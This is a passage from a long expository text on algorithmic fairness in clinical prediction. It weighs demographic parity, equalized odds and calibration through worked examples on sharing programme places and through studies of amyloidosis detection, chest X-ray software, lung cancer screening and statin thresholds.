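Suppose a model satisfies demographic parity by flagging 15% of each group. In group A, 20% of patients have the outcome, so at least 5% of the group must be false negatives. In group B, 11% have the outcome, so at least 4% must be false positives. The two error rates add up to at least 9%, which is the difference in base rates, so at least one group must have an error rate of 4.5% or more. No other shared selection rate gives a smaller minimum total.

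This minimum is far below the errors of most clinical models. At the 20% threshold, the example model already misclassifies 35% of group A and 17% of group B, which add up to 52%. The bound also treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas a 20% threshold implies that a missed case is four times as bad. The bound is useful mainly as proof that better prediction cannot eliminate this minimum error.

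### What zero Jensen-Shannon disparity does to calibration

Zhao and Gordon also prove a Jensen-Shannon version of their bound. It concerns the representation of each patient that a model uses to make its final yes-or-no decision, which could be the risk score itself:

error in group A + error in group B ≥ ½ × [√JSD(outcomes) − √JSD(representations)]²

The bound applies only if the groups' outcomes differ at least as much as their representations, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. When the representations are identical, the bound is half the divergence between the outcomes. For base rates of 20% and 11%, that divergence is 0.011 bits, so the two errors must total at least 0.56%. The simpler bound gives 9% for the same case, so a team gains nothing by using the Jensen-Shannon version.

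It also gives no information about a model that is calibrated within both groups. In such a model, a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in each group, so group membership can't be predicted better from outcomes than from scores. The divergence between the groups' scores is therefore at least as large as the divergence between their outcomes. In the example, the score divergence is 0.073 bits and the outcome divergence is 0.011 bits. Any calibrated score for these two groups must have a disparity of at least 0.011 bits, and only a perfect model would reach that minimum.

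A model trained until the Jensen-Shannon disparity between whole groups is 0 cannot be calibrated in both groups. A disparity of 0 means the groups have identical score distributions and so the same average score, but calibrated scores would average 20% in group A and 11% in group B, matching the groups' outcome rates.

One way to make the distributions match is to rank the patients in each group by score and give those at the same rank the average of their two scores. The 100 highest-ranked patients in each group would keep their score of 50%. The next 100 have a risk of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, and all of them would receive a score of 35%. Doctors would underestimate the risk of these patients in group A and overestimate it in group B.

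A team that wants demographic parity only in its decisions can leave the scores unchanged and use a different threshold for each group. The scores remain accurate for other purposes, and anyone can see that the groups face different standards.

### Sharing out 700 places under each target

Suppose the patients in the example are candidates for a programme with 700 places, and the aim is to reach as many as possible of the 310 who will have the outcome. The table shows the programme's best result under each rule. When only some patients with the same score can get places under a rule, a lottery chooses among them, so the numbers are averages.

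| Rule | Places in group A | Places in group B | Cases found in group A (of 200) | Cases found in group B (of 110) | All cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 20% | 500 | 200 | 175 | 70 | 245 |
| Demographic parity | 350 | 350 | 145 | 77.5 | 222.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 336 | 364 | 142 | 78 | 220 |
| Equalized odds | 368 | 332 | 139 | 77 | 216 |

Demographic parity moves 150 places from group A patients with a 20% risk to group B patients with a 5% risk. The programme then misses 30 more cases in group A and finds 7.5 more in group B, which is four missed for each extra case found. A health system could have reasons to accept that ratio, but it ought to know it before deciding.

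Equal opportunity requires moving 164 places in the same direction, which makes the true positive rate (TPR) 71.1% in both groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a similar shift in diabetes screening, where equal false negative rates would require a lower threshold for white patients than for Asian patients.

The programme finds the fewest cases under equalized odds, with a TPR of 69.6% and an FPR of 28.7% in both groups. To reach that TPR, it has to admit 132 group B patients with a risk of only 5%. In group A, it could find 75.5% of cases at the same FPR, but equalized odds requires equal TPRs, so it has to select group A patients less accurately than it could.

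For example, it could admit all 250 group A patients with a risk of 50%, 55 of the 250 with a risk of 20%, and 63 of the 500 with a risk of 5%. That would leave 195 patients with a risk of 20% without a place, while 63 patients from the same group with a risk of 5% got one. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that Hardt and his co-authors also relied on partly random decisions to achieve equalized odds.

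In this example, a model that satisfies equalized odds finds fewer cases in both groups than one that satisfies demographic parity. This will not be true of every model, but it shows that a target that looks more clinically sensible can still lead to fewer cases being found in every group.

### How approximate targets soften the conflicts

Few teams would insist on exact equality, and the conflicts are milder if they accept small gaps. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. For scores that are calibrated in both groups, the equation from their proof also shows how large the gaps must be:

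p(A) × G₁ + [1 − p(A)] × G₀ = [p(A) − p(B)] × (1 − separation)

Here p(A) and p(B) are the base rates. G₁ is how much higher the average score is in group A than in group B among patients with the outcome, and G₀ is the same difference among patients without it. Separation is the average score of group B patients with the outcome minus the average score of those without it. In the example, separation is 0.19, so the weighted average of G₁ and G₀ must be 0.09 × (1 − 0.19), or about 7 percentage points.

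If the base rates were 20% and 19% and separation stayed the same, the weighted average would be less than 1 point. It would also fall to 1.8 points if the base rates stayed at 20% and 11% but a better model raised separation to 0.8. Improving the model therefore eases the conflict between equalized odds and calibration, but it does not help with demographic parity, because even a model that could identify every case would have to misclassify some patients to equalize selection rates.

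Zhao and Gordon show that relaxing demographic parity to allow a gap in selection rates lowers the minimum total error by the size of that gap. With base rates of 20% and 11%, the minimum is 9% when selection rates must be equal, 4% when they may differ by 5 percentage points, and zero when they may differ by 9 points.

They also trained models to predict income from US census data with increasing pressure towards parity between men and women. Moderate pressure cut the gap in selection rates from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the total of the two groups' errors rose only from 27.5% to 29.5%. Ten times as much pressure narrowed the gap to 2.8 points but raised the total error to 36.0%. Although these results come from one dataset with no medical outcomes, they suggest that a team should plot the total error for several sizes of permitted gap, since closing the last part of a gap may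 add far more error than closing the rest.

In the 700-place example, the number of cases found falls steadily as the selection rates get closer, because each place that moves goes from a patient with a 20% risk to one with a 5% risk. If the programme accepted a gap of 10 percentage points in selection rates, it would admit 400 patients from group A and 300 from group B and find 230 cases. That is 15 fewer than with one threshold, compared with 22.5 fewer under exact parity.

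### Infra-marginality

The shared threshold of 20% treats patients with the same risk alike, but it misses a larger share of the cases in group B, where more patients are at low risk. Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. An auditor checking whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone needs to look at patients at the margin, just above or just below the threshold. Error rates also include patients far from the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore conclude that a difference in error rates mainly reflects the groups' risk distributions and is poor evidence about the quality of the decisions.

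*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes a hypothetical case in which this misleads an investigation of police searches. Officers search "blue" drivers if the chance of finding contraband is at least 25%, but search "red" drivers only if it is at least 30%. Yet their search rates and the rates at which they find contraband suggest that they discriminate against red drivers.

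The same thing can happen in a clinic, for example if staff openly apply a threshold of 50% to group A and 20% to group B.

| | Group A (threshold 50%) | Group B (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| FPR | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| Patients with a risk of 20% | All 250 refused | All 100 accepted |

An auditor who checked only for equalized odds would find gaps of about one percentage point and would probably approve the policy, even though the policy refuses patients in one group and accepts patients with the same risk in the other.

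A developer can also equalize error rates by making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel started with a model of violent reoffending whose AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Its FPR was higher for Black defendants. They then merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave each merged set its average score, so the Black defendants still above the threshold were no longer the riskiest. The FPRs became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

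Calibration can conceal unfair treatment too. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such treatment with redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their finances. If a developer gave every patient in group B a score of 11%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody in the group would reach the 20% threshold and the clinic would miss all 110 cases. A team that relies on calibration must therefore also check that the model uses the available information equally well in each group.

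Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer applying one threshold to the most accurate risk estimates available. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, reach a similar position for health care. If a model is calibrated in every group and each kind of error does the same harm to everyone, the same threshold gives every group its highest net benefit. Enforcing equalized odds or demographic parity then tends to reduce that benefit by moving the threshold, distorting the scores or making the model fit less well.

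The argument assumes that recorded outcomes are equally accurate in each group and that places are unlimited. In the 700-place example, a single threshold finds the most cases overall, but each of the other rules finds more cases in group B than it does.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

One argument for equal error rates is that patients with equal need should have an equal chance of a place. At the shared threshold, a patient in group A who will have the outcome has an 88% chance of a place, compared with 64% for such a patient in group B. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that supports this argument. They consider a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm.

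The fair choice depends on what justifies treating a patient. If illness itself justifies treatment, two sick patients should have the same chance of a place, as equal opportunity requires. If the justification is the patient's risk, given what the clinic can know at the time, two patients with a 20% risk should have the same chance, which supports a single threshold. A sick patient in the 5% risk category has a strong claim to care, but the clinic cannot tell that patient apart from the other 19 in every 20 who will not have the outcome.

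Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines that everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the labels to predict heads whenever the chance is above 50%. If half the coins in the first room have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, and the chances in the second room are 60% and 40%, both rooms have a base rate of 50%. However, the algorithm has an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 90% in the first room, and an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 60% in the second.

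In Hedden's example, nobody seems to have been treated unfairly, because the algorithm uses the best possible information and ignores which room each person is in. With the numbers he chooses, its predictions still violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including equal error rates and demographic parity. They satisfy only calibration within groups, which he thinks is the only criterion that might be necessary for fairness. He accepts that violating the others can be evidence of bias.

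*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses a more ordinary case, in which a teacher grades papers from two sections of a class using the same imperfect criteria. The error rates may differ between the sections, but no student seems to have grounds for complaint.

When base rates differ, a calibrated model will almost always have unequal error rates. Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that anyone who considers both calibration and equal error rates necessary for fairness therefore has to accept that nearly every prediction is unfair in some way. Long avoids this conclusion by denying that equal false positive rates are either necessary or sufficient for a fair procedure.

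*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replies that Hedden's example differs from most real predictions. One can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it repeatedly, so the number on the label describes that coin. A doctor cannot repeat a patient's next ten years, so has to estimate the risk from what happened to other people. Viganò and her colleagues argue that predicting from other people's outcomes conflicts with a person's right to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that right. Such predictions may therefore have to meet extra conditions to be fair, and equal error rates could be one of them.

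This reply shows that the coin example does not settle the question for medicine, but not that equal error rates are the right extra condition. In the 700-place example, equal opportunity gives places to group B patients with a 5% risk instead of group A patients with a 20% risk, which does not seem to treat patients more as individuals.

A more practical difference between coins and patients is that the coin labels are as informative as they can be, whereas a clinical score depends on which facts the developers collected. If one group's scores cluster in the middle because its medical records are incomplete, better records could separate its high-risk and low-risk patients. Even if the scores were calibrated, members of that group could reasonably complain that the health system had not gathered the information. Unequal error rates would be a symptom of the incomplete records, and forcing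 the rates to match would not supply the missing information.

Most clinical models advise a clinician, so Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, think that the clinician's final diagnosis or treatment recommendation has to be fair and that much of this debate is about the wrong decision. A clinician might correct a biased score or introduce a new bias. In an experiment they cite on criminal risk scores, people given an algorithm's assessment tended to raise the risk estimate for Black defendants and lower it for white defendants. Grote and Keeling know of no similar study in health care.

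Grote and Keeling's main example is an algorithm that estimates knee pain from X-rays. Researchers developed the standard grading system in the 1960s on a white British population, and it explains only a small part of why Black and poorer patients in the United States report more pain. The algorithm was trained on a more diverse group and explains much more. Grote and Keeling suppose that it is more accurate for Black patients than white patients, though they admit that this is speculative. They argue that doctors could use it despite the unequal performance if the final diagnoses were fair.

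A team still has to choose a criterion, because someone must decide what makes a final diagnosis fair. Grote and Keeling say that patients have a complaint if their group's diagnoses are less accurate, or miss more cases, because of bias somewhere in the process. On that view, patients have no complaint about the gap between groups A and B if it comes only from the groups' different risk distributions, but they would if it arose because clinicians ignored high scores in group B. A team can tell these two causes apart only if it records both the model's recommendations and the clinicians' decisions.

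## Equalized odds for diagnosis, screening and treatment thresholds

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by its sensitivity and specificity, and equalized odds requires both to be the same in every group of patients. The criterion suits diagnosis because a biopsy, culture or scan can often establish who had the disease, which gives a team a more reliable way to check a model's errors than billing codes. It also suits diagnosis because a missed case harms a patient whom everyone involved is trying to help. A model can meet the criterion even when the disease is more common in one group than in another.

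### A heart disease with unequal base rates

In transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle and causes heart failure. The disease is more common among Black Americans, and doctors miss it more often in them. Drugs can now stop it from getting worse. Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues compared four models for detecting it in an 11-hospital health system (*Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, 2025). They matched confirmed cases to other heart failure patients of similar age and sex, aiming for a cohort in which 5% had the disease. The final comparison covered 176 cases and 3,192 controls.

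A model based on insurance claims had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, and was dropped from the fairness analysis. The other three were the Mayo score (AUC 0.79), which adds up points for factors such as age, sex and heart measurements, and two neural networks that read heart ultrasound videos (AUCs 0.88 and 0.92). The base rate in this cohort was 20% among Black patients and 4% among white patients.

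| Model | TPR: white, Black | FPR: white, Black | Selection rate, Black relative to white | PPV, Black relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo score | 64%, 68% | 14%, 14% | 1.55 times | 3.44 times |
| EchoNet-LVH | 56%, 54% | 1%, 4% | 3.85 times | 1.26 times |
| EchoGo Amyloidosis | 83%, 88% | 8%, 18% | 2.91 times | 1.85 times |

All three models fail demographic parity by a wide margin, and a team should want them to. EchoGo Amyloidosis flags about 11% of white patients. If it flagged only 11% of the 302 Black patients, or 33 people, it would miss 26 of the 59 who had the disease even if every flag were correct.

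Hourmozdi and colleagues gave most weight to equal opportunity, because missed diagnoses are the existing problem for Black patients. They concluded that the models carried a low risk of harm from racial bias. The TPRs are only weak evidence for this, because the sample included just 59 Black and 103 white cases. A rough 95% interval for the TPR gap in EchoNet-LVH runs from 18 percentage points in favour of white patients to 14 in favour of Black patients.

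Equal opportunity also does not constrain the false positive rate (the FPR column). Among patients without the disease, EchoGo Amyloidosis flags Black patients more than twice as often as white patients, and each false positive leads to more tests. But a flagged Black patient is also more likely to have the disease (about 54%, against 29% for a flagged white patient), so the higher false positive rate is not clear evidence of a fault. A shared threshold tends to produce both gaps when base rates differ.

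Some of those false positives may have been true cases. Heart failure patients could enter the control group without a biopsy or a nuclear scan, so some of them may have had undiagnosed amyloidosis. If doctors miss the disease more often in Black patients, some of the roughly 44 Black controls whom EchoGo Amyloidosis flagged could have had it. Even for a disease with a good reference test, a team can verify outcomes only for the patients who had the test.

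The analysis also excluded 1,432 of the original 4,800 patients because at least one of the ultrasound models could not give a usable prediction for them. Software cannot help a patient whose video it cannot read, so a team should compare how often predictions fail in each group as well as the TPRs.

### When equal TPR alone is the better demand

A positive result from a screening or triage tool often leads only to a closer look by a clinician. A false positive then wastes some time, while a false negative can delay treatment for months. In that case a team has good reason to require equal TPRs across groups and let the FPRs differ.

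Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, describe several problems with setting a different threshold for each group to equalize both TPR and FPR. Small groups have too few patients for a reliable threshold. Combining race, sex and age multiplies the number of thresholds. People do not always report their race consistently. If the groups' ROC curves do not cross at the required point, the team also has to add randomness to some patients' results. Equalizing TPR alone is easy to do by moving thresholds, but it still requires knowing each patient's group and can leave large differences in FPR.

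In the invented example of groups A and B, the model finds 87.5% of cases in group A and 64% in group B at a threshold of 20%. To raise group B to 87.5% by changing only its threshold, the clinic would have to flag about 525 of the 800 patients with a 5% risk. This would find 26 more cases but add 499 false positives, raising group B's FPR from 15% to 71%, compared with 41% in group A.

A clinic that accepts 19 false positives for each case it finds should use a 5% threshold for both groups. Equal TPR is therefore more useful as a goal for how well the model detects cases in each group than as a reason to change thresholds. When a false positive leads to an unpleasant or risky procedure, such as catheterization with UTICalc, the team should also compare FPRs and report them separately from TPRs, rather than in the merged figure that Matos and colleagues reject.

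### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Much of the concern about unequal TPRs in diagnosis comes from software that reads chest X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections from American hospitals, and on all three combined. The combined set had 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The software could label an image with any of several diseases or with "no finding". The researchers measured how many patients with a disease were labeled "no finding", because a hospital using the software for triage might make those patients wait.

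In the Boston collection, which recorded race and insurance, the software missed disease more often in female, Black and Hispanic patients, in patients under 20, and in those with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Rates of missed disease were often even higher in patients who belonged to two of these groups. In the collection from a government research hospital, the software instead missed disease more often in men and in patients over 80, though few test images came from the oldest patients.

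Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the software was biased towards calling these patients healthy, since noise alone would have increased both kinds of error.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker reply in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that a single threshold would produce the same pattern if disease were more common in some groups than in others. It was in the Stanford collection, where 7% of white women over 40 had no finding, compared with 15% of those under 40. For Black women the figures were 9% and 21%. Software that correctly rates young patients as more likely to be healthy will also classify more sick young patients as healthy.

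Another result in the original study fits this explanation. When the software reported no finding, it was less likely to be wrong for young patients than for old ones, and less likely to be wrong for women than for men. A clean result was therefore more reliable in the groups where the software missed a larger share of disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence differs but still want equal rates of missed disease, because a sick patient is no better off for belonging to a group in which the disease is rare. This is the argument that patients with equal need should have an equal chance of care, which better data cannot settle.

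Better data could settle the dispute about labels. Software extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports, and in one check its "no finding" labels matched radiologists' own annotations with an F1 score of only 0.76 (the score combines the TPR and PPV and has a maximum of 1). The researchers also tested each model on images from the same collection as its training images. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that if doctors had missed more disease in one group, the test labels would contain the same error, which could make a biased model appear fair or a fair model appear biased.

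In the earlier example of unequal testing, groups A and B each have 200 ill patients, but doctors have diagnosed only 100 of those in group B. Suppose a model flags 80% of all ill patients and 10% of all healthy patients in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds for actual illness. Measured against recorded diagnoses, its FPR is 10% in group A and 18% in group B, because 80 of the apparent false positives in group B are ill patients who haven't been diagnosed. Retraining the model to remove that gap could make it miss more disease in group B.

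### A comparison with radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, used a better design for separating faults in the model from differences between patients. They tested CheXzero, which was trained on X-rays paired with doctors' written reports, without disease labels. On 666 images labeled by expert radiologists, they compared its errors with those of three other radiologists who had read the same images.

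CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings, but its false negative rates differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did. Differences in how common each finding was are unlikely to explain all of this larger disparity, because the radiologists assessed the same patients. Some of it could still come from the thresholds that the software and the radiologists used to separate normal from abnormal.

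The direction of these results is more convincing than their reported precision. Black patients provided about 5% of the full collection, so a test set with the same mix would have about 36 images from them, and fewer with any one finding. Yet Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶. They probably treated each of their 1,000 bootstrap resamples as a separate observation, which would make the p-values much smaller than the sample justifies.

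They also tested the model on 48 findings in a Spanish image collection. False negative rates differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 findings. The age gap reached 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, which are devices rather than diseases. They appeared in only 163 images, so the gap probably reflects a very small number of patients in one age group.

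A simple classifier could also use CheXzero's internal data to identify female patients with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. Yang and colleagues suggest that this demographic information might cause the unequal error rates. Its presence does not prove that the model misuses it, because X-rays of women and men differ whether or not the patients are ill, and even an ideal model can have unequal error rates when groups differ in this way.

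Yang and colleagues tried naming the patient's group in the text prompt. This reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding", but not for pneumonia.

### Similar AUCs with different errors

A team that compares only AUCs can overlook large differences in error rates. Markus gave an example in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, presented to OHDSI, an international network for research on health records. The study used one Dutch primary care database to predict dementia within five years in 30,985 people aged 55 to 84, and readmission within 30 days of a hospital stay in 44,938 people.

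The best readmission model had an AUC of 0.62 for men and 0.63 for women, and the best dementia model had an AUC of 0.85 for men and 0.84 for women. TPR and FPR were both lower for women than for men in the readmission task, and both higher in the dementia task.

These gaps need different explanations. Hospitals readmitted 12.2% of men and 9.8% of women, so a calibrated model would tend to flag a smaller share of women, both among patients who were readmitted and among those who were not. Different base rates alone do not explain why the dementia model flagged more women, because slightly fewer women than men had a recorded diagnosis (2.1% against 2.5%). The model may overestimate women's risk, or doctors may under-record dementia in women. A team should investigate both before it uses the score.

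Markus concludes that discrimination and calibration are not enough to reveal unequal performance. The result supports this for discrimination but not for calibration, which the study measured only with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes. The Brier score hardly changes when an outcome is rare. The best dementia model scored 0.021, and a model that gave everyone the average risk of 2.3% would have scored about 0.022. A calibration curve for each sex would be a much better test.

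Training a separate model for each sex widened the gaps in TPR and FPR, especially for dementia, and did not improve accuracy overall. Each model was trained on only about half the patients.

### Lung cancer screening and the harm of equal rates

The case against equalized odds is strongest when doctors act on a risk score at a threshold that reflects benefits and harms. Coots and colleagues applied a lung cancer risk model to people in a large American screening trial. At the recommended threshold of 2%, the share of people selected and the share of cancers missed both differed greatly between racial groups. The last two columns of the table show the thresholds that would equalize each rate across groups.

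| Group | Share above 2% | False negative rate at 2% | Threshold to screen 62% of each group | Threshold for a false negative rate of about 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |

Much of the difference comes from infra-marginality, because more Black and white people in the trial had risks well above 2%. Either kind of equality would require lowering the threshold for Hispanic and Asian people and raising it for Black people.

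At a 2% threshold, the same as UTICalc's for catheterization, the benefit of one useful scan equals the harm of 49 needless ones. Among 1,000 Hispanic people with a risk of 1.1%, about 11 will have cancer. The harm from scanning the other 989, through false alarms, biopsies and sometimes surgery, would equal the benefit of about 20 useful scans. Screening this group would therefore do net harm equal to the benefit of about nine useful scans.

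Black people with risks between 2% and 2.3% would lose scans that are worth having. For every 1,000 people at 2.3%, the loss equals the benefit of about three useful scans. If the programme equalized screening rates instead, it would also refuse Black people with risks up to 2.6%, where the loss is about six useful scans per 1,000 people. A policy meant to help minorities would also give Hispanic and Asian people scans that harm them on average.

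This argument assumes that the expected benefits and harms of a scan are equal at a risk of 2%. Suppose instead that the benefits outweigh the harms at any risk above 1%, and the programme chose 2% to save money. Hispanic and Asian people would then gain from the lower thresholds, but Black people would still lose from the higher one. A threshold of 1% for everyone would be better than either policy.

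The right threshold is not obvious. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use a risk of 1.5% for lung cancer screening and report that programmes in the United Kingdom and the United States do the same. If 1.5% is right, then under a 2% threshold, people in every group whose risk falls between the two would miss useful scans.

The losses are also small for people close to the threshold. Coots and colleagues make this point about diabetes, comparing models with and without race. The model without race was badly calibrated, but 94% of people received the same screening recommendation from both, and including race raised total benefit by only 0.2%. People whose recommendation changed were mostly near the threshold and had little to gain or lose. By the same reasoning, moving the lung cancer threshold for white people from 2% to 2.1% would do little harm, while moving it for Hispanic people from 2%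 to 1.1% would do much more.

### Statins and guideline thresholds

Forcing a model to meet equalized odds can change what its scores mean. Under American guidelines, doctors should consider a statin when a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin when it is above 20%. Researchers tested two fairness adjustments on data from 25,619 people in six long-running studies. One recalibrated the model separately for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The other penalized differences in false positive and false negative rates between these groups at both thresholds during training.

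The researchers then checked the actual risk of patients who had scores exactly at the guideline thresholds.

| Version of the model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness adjustment | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated for each group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained towards equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The equalized odds version brought the groups' error rates closer together. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of their FPRs fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But a doctor who used its scores with the guidelines would offer statins to many patients with a risk of only about 4%, and would not consider high-intensity treatment for many whose risk was above 40%. The AUC fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, so someone checking it would have missed the problem.

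Because base rates differed, a model closer to equalized odds was likely to be less well calibrated, but the error at 20% was surprisingly large. This result applies to one way of training a model. A team that instead sets a different threshold for each group can leave the scores unchanged. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a finding by Pfohl's team that adding fairness terms to training typically does not increase net benefit.

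Recalibration also has drawbacks. It raised the standard deviation of the groups' false negative rates at the 7.5% threshold from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. It also appears to have worsened calibration for Black men at the higher threshold, where the actual risk of men with that score went from about 17% to 27%, although the interval around the second figure was wide. The researchers had only 2,562 people for recalibration, and few of them had high scores. A team should therefore check each group's calibration near the treatment threshold before and after any adjustment.

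### Three replies to the case for a single threshold

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allow the best threshold to differ by group because a treatment can work less well in one group than in another. For example, suppose poor access to surgery halves the benefit of lung screening in one group. The harm of a needless scan stays the same, so the threshold for that group should rise from 2% to about 3.9%. If the benefit were instead one and a half times the usual, the threshold would fall to about 1.3%.

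These thresholds depend on what happens to patients after a scan, so they may not equalize error rates. They can also penalize a group twice, since a group with poor follow-up care would be screened less because of it. In that case, the health system should try to improve the follow-up care before raising the threshold.

A shared threshold can benefit deprived groups more than better-off ones. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled lung cancer screening in 480,488 people in Britain at a single threshold of 1.5%. Compared with no screening, subgroup net benefit rose by 5 units per 10,000 people in the most deprived fifth and by about 1 in the least deprived. The difference in net benefit between the two fifths shrank from 42 to 38 units per 10,000, although the model was not designed to equalize any measure across groups.

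Another reply is that a score may be less accurate for some groups. In the lung cancer table, the model puts almost the same share of Hispanic and Asian people above 2%, yet it misses 44% of cancers in Hispanic people and 28% in Asian people. Perhaps fewer Hispanic people have very high risks. But the model may also lack a predictor that matters more for them, or the difference may be due to chance because there were few cancers. Neither lowering the threshold for Hispanic people nor leaving it at 2% would fix a missing predictor.

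A gap in error rates can reveal a fault even if eliminating the gap should not be the goal. The official US criteria for lung cancer screening use age and smoking history rather than a calculated risk. Studies cited by Coots and colleagues found that these criteria miss a larger share of lung cancers in Black people than in white people. Coots and colleagues object that this comparison ignores differences in risk, but those differences should produce the opposite gap, since their own risk model misses 10% of cancers in Black people and 13% in white people at a shared threshold.

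The most likely explanation is that Black people must be at higher risk to qualify for a scan under the smoking criteria. The studies and the trial covered different people, so the comparison is not exact. The gap was still a useful warning, and the remedy would be to select people by risk rather than to equalize the false negative rates.

### Equalized odds as a target or a check

Equalized odds is a sound target when a reference test establishes the outcome equally well in every group, the disease looks the same across groups, and each kind of error does similar harm to everyone. It fits best when clinicians receive a yes-or-no result, for example from fracture-detection software, and no guideline sets a risk threshold for action. In such cases, differences in base rates do not justify unequal error rates.

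Even here, the team also needs a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR. In their 2025 analysis of ideal models, Pfohl and colleagues show that if groups differ only in how common the disease is, any model that does not use group membership satisfies equalized odds, however inaccurate it is. Satisfying equalized odds is therefore no evidence that a model is good. If a model fails, the disease looks different in one group, the records are wrong, or the model is using group membership.

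For statins, lung screening and other decisions at a fixed risk threshold, equalized odds is better as a check. The team should first test calibration in each group and then work out which error rates the scores themselves would lead it to expect:

Expected TPR = (sum of scores at or above the threshold) / (sum of all scores)

Expected FPR = (sum of 1 − score at or above the threshold) / (sum of 1 − score for all patients)

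In group B of the invented example, the scores at or above 20% add up to 70 and all the scores add up to 110, so the expected TPR is 64%. If the model found only 50% of group B's cases in practice, the difference in risk between groups A and B could not explain the 14-point shortfall, and the team should look for miscalibration or faulty records. This method does not detect a score that is calibrated but uninformative, so the team should also compare AUCs.

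Improving the model can also widen one of the gaps. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, adding group membership improved predictions and net benefit whenever it carried information that the other predictors lacked, but TPR and FPR often rose or fell together. A team that rejected every change that widened a gap could end up with a worse model for all its patients.

The team should also compare the model's errors with those of whatever it would replace. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* reports that an algorithm underdiagnosed autism in children from marginalized groups, whereas the original diagnostic measures had overdiagnosed children. The algorithm failed some fairness tests, probably because autism was so common in the sample. Whether those children would be better off with the algorithm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does,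 which fairness tests do not measure.

Equalized odds is unsuitable as a target and unreliable as a check when doctors diagnose the disease less often in one group and nobody has tested the patients they missed. A hospital that wants to know whether an amyloidosis model works equally well for Black patients should scan a random sample of those the model did not flag, as well as those it did.

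## Demographic parity and score distributions for sharing out limited care

Kent, Paulus and colleagues wrote *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* (2020) early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. They think ranking matters more than calibration when care is scarce, because capacity sets the threshold. A programme with 40 places takes the 40 patients with the highest scores, whether those scores are 10% or 60%.

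Ranking patients from several groups on one list by predicted risk is safe only if any miscalibration is the same in every group. Suppose a model predicts risk correctly for one group but halves it for another. A patient from the second group with a true risk of 30% then scores 15% and ranks below a patient from the first group with a risk of 20%. Teams that use a single list therefore still have to check calibration in each group.

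### The case for and against equal shares

The case for demographic parity is that when patients compete for places and no group has a stronger claim, each group should get places in proportion to its number of candidates. Unlike error rates, selection rates also don't rely on records of need, which may understate true need in a group with poor access to care. The public can easily check selection rates if they know who applied and who got a place, while error rates may take years to emerge.

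The main objection to demographic parity is that it selects the same proportion of each group even when the groups' needs differ. In the earlier example with 700 places, an average of 222.5 cases were found under demographic parity, compared with 245 under a single threshold.

Demographic parity makes up for records that understate a group's need only if true need is equal across groups, which weakens the argument for using it on those grounds. The cost-based algorithm for care management understated Black patients' illness, yet demographic parity would have reduced their share of places.

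### Why changing capacity calls for a distribution measure

Parity at one threshold can disappear when a programme gains or loses places. Groups A and C from the earlier calculations each have 500 patients who score 20% or more, but 250 patients in group A score 50%, compared with only 50 patients in group C. The table shows how many patients from each group get a place as the programme shrinks, with ties broken by lottery.

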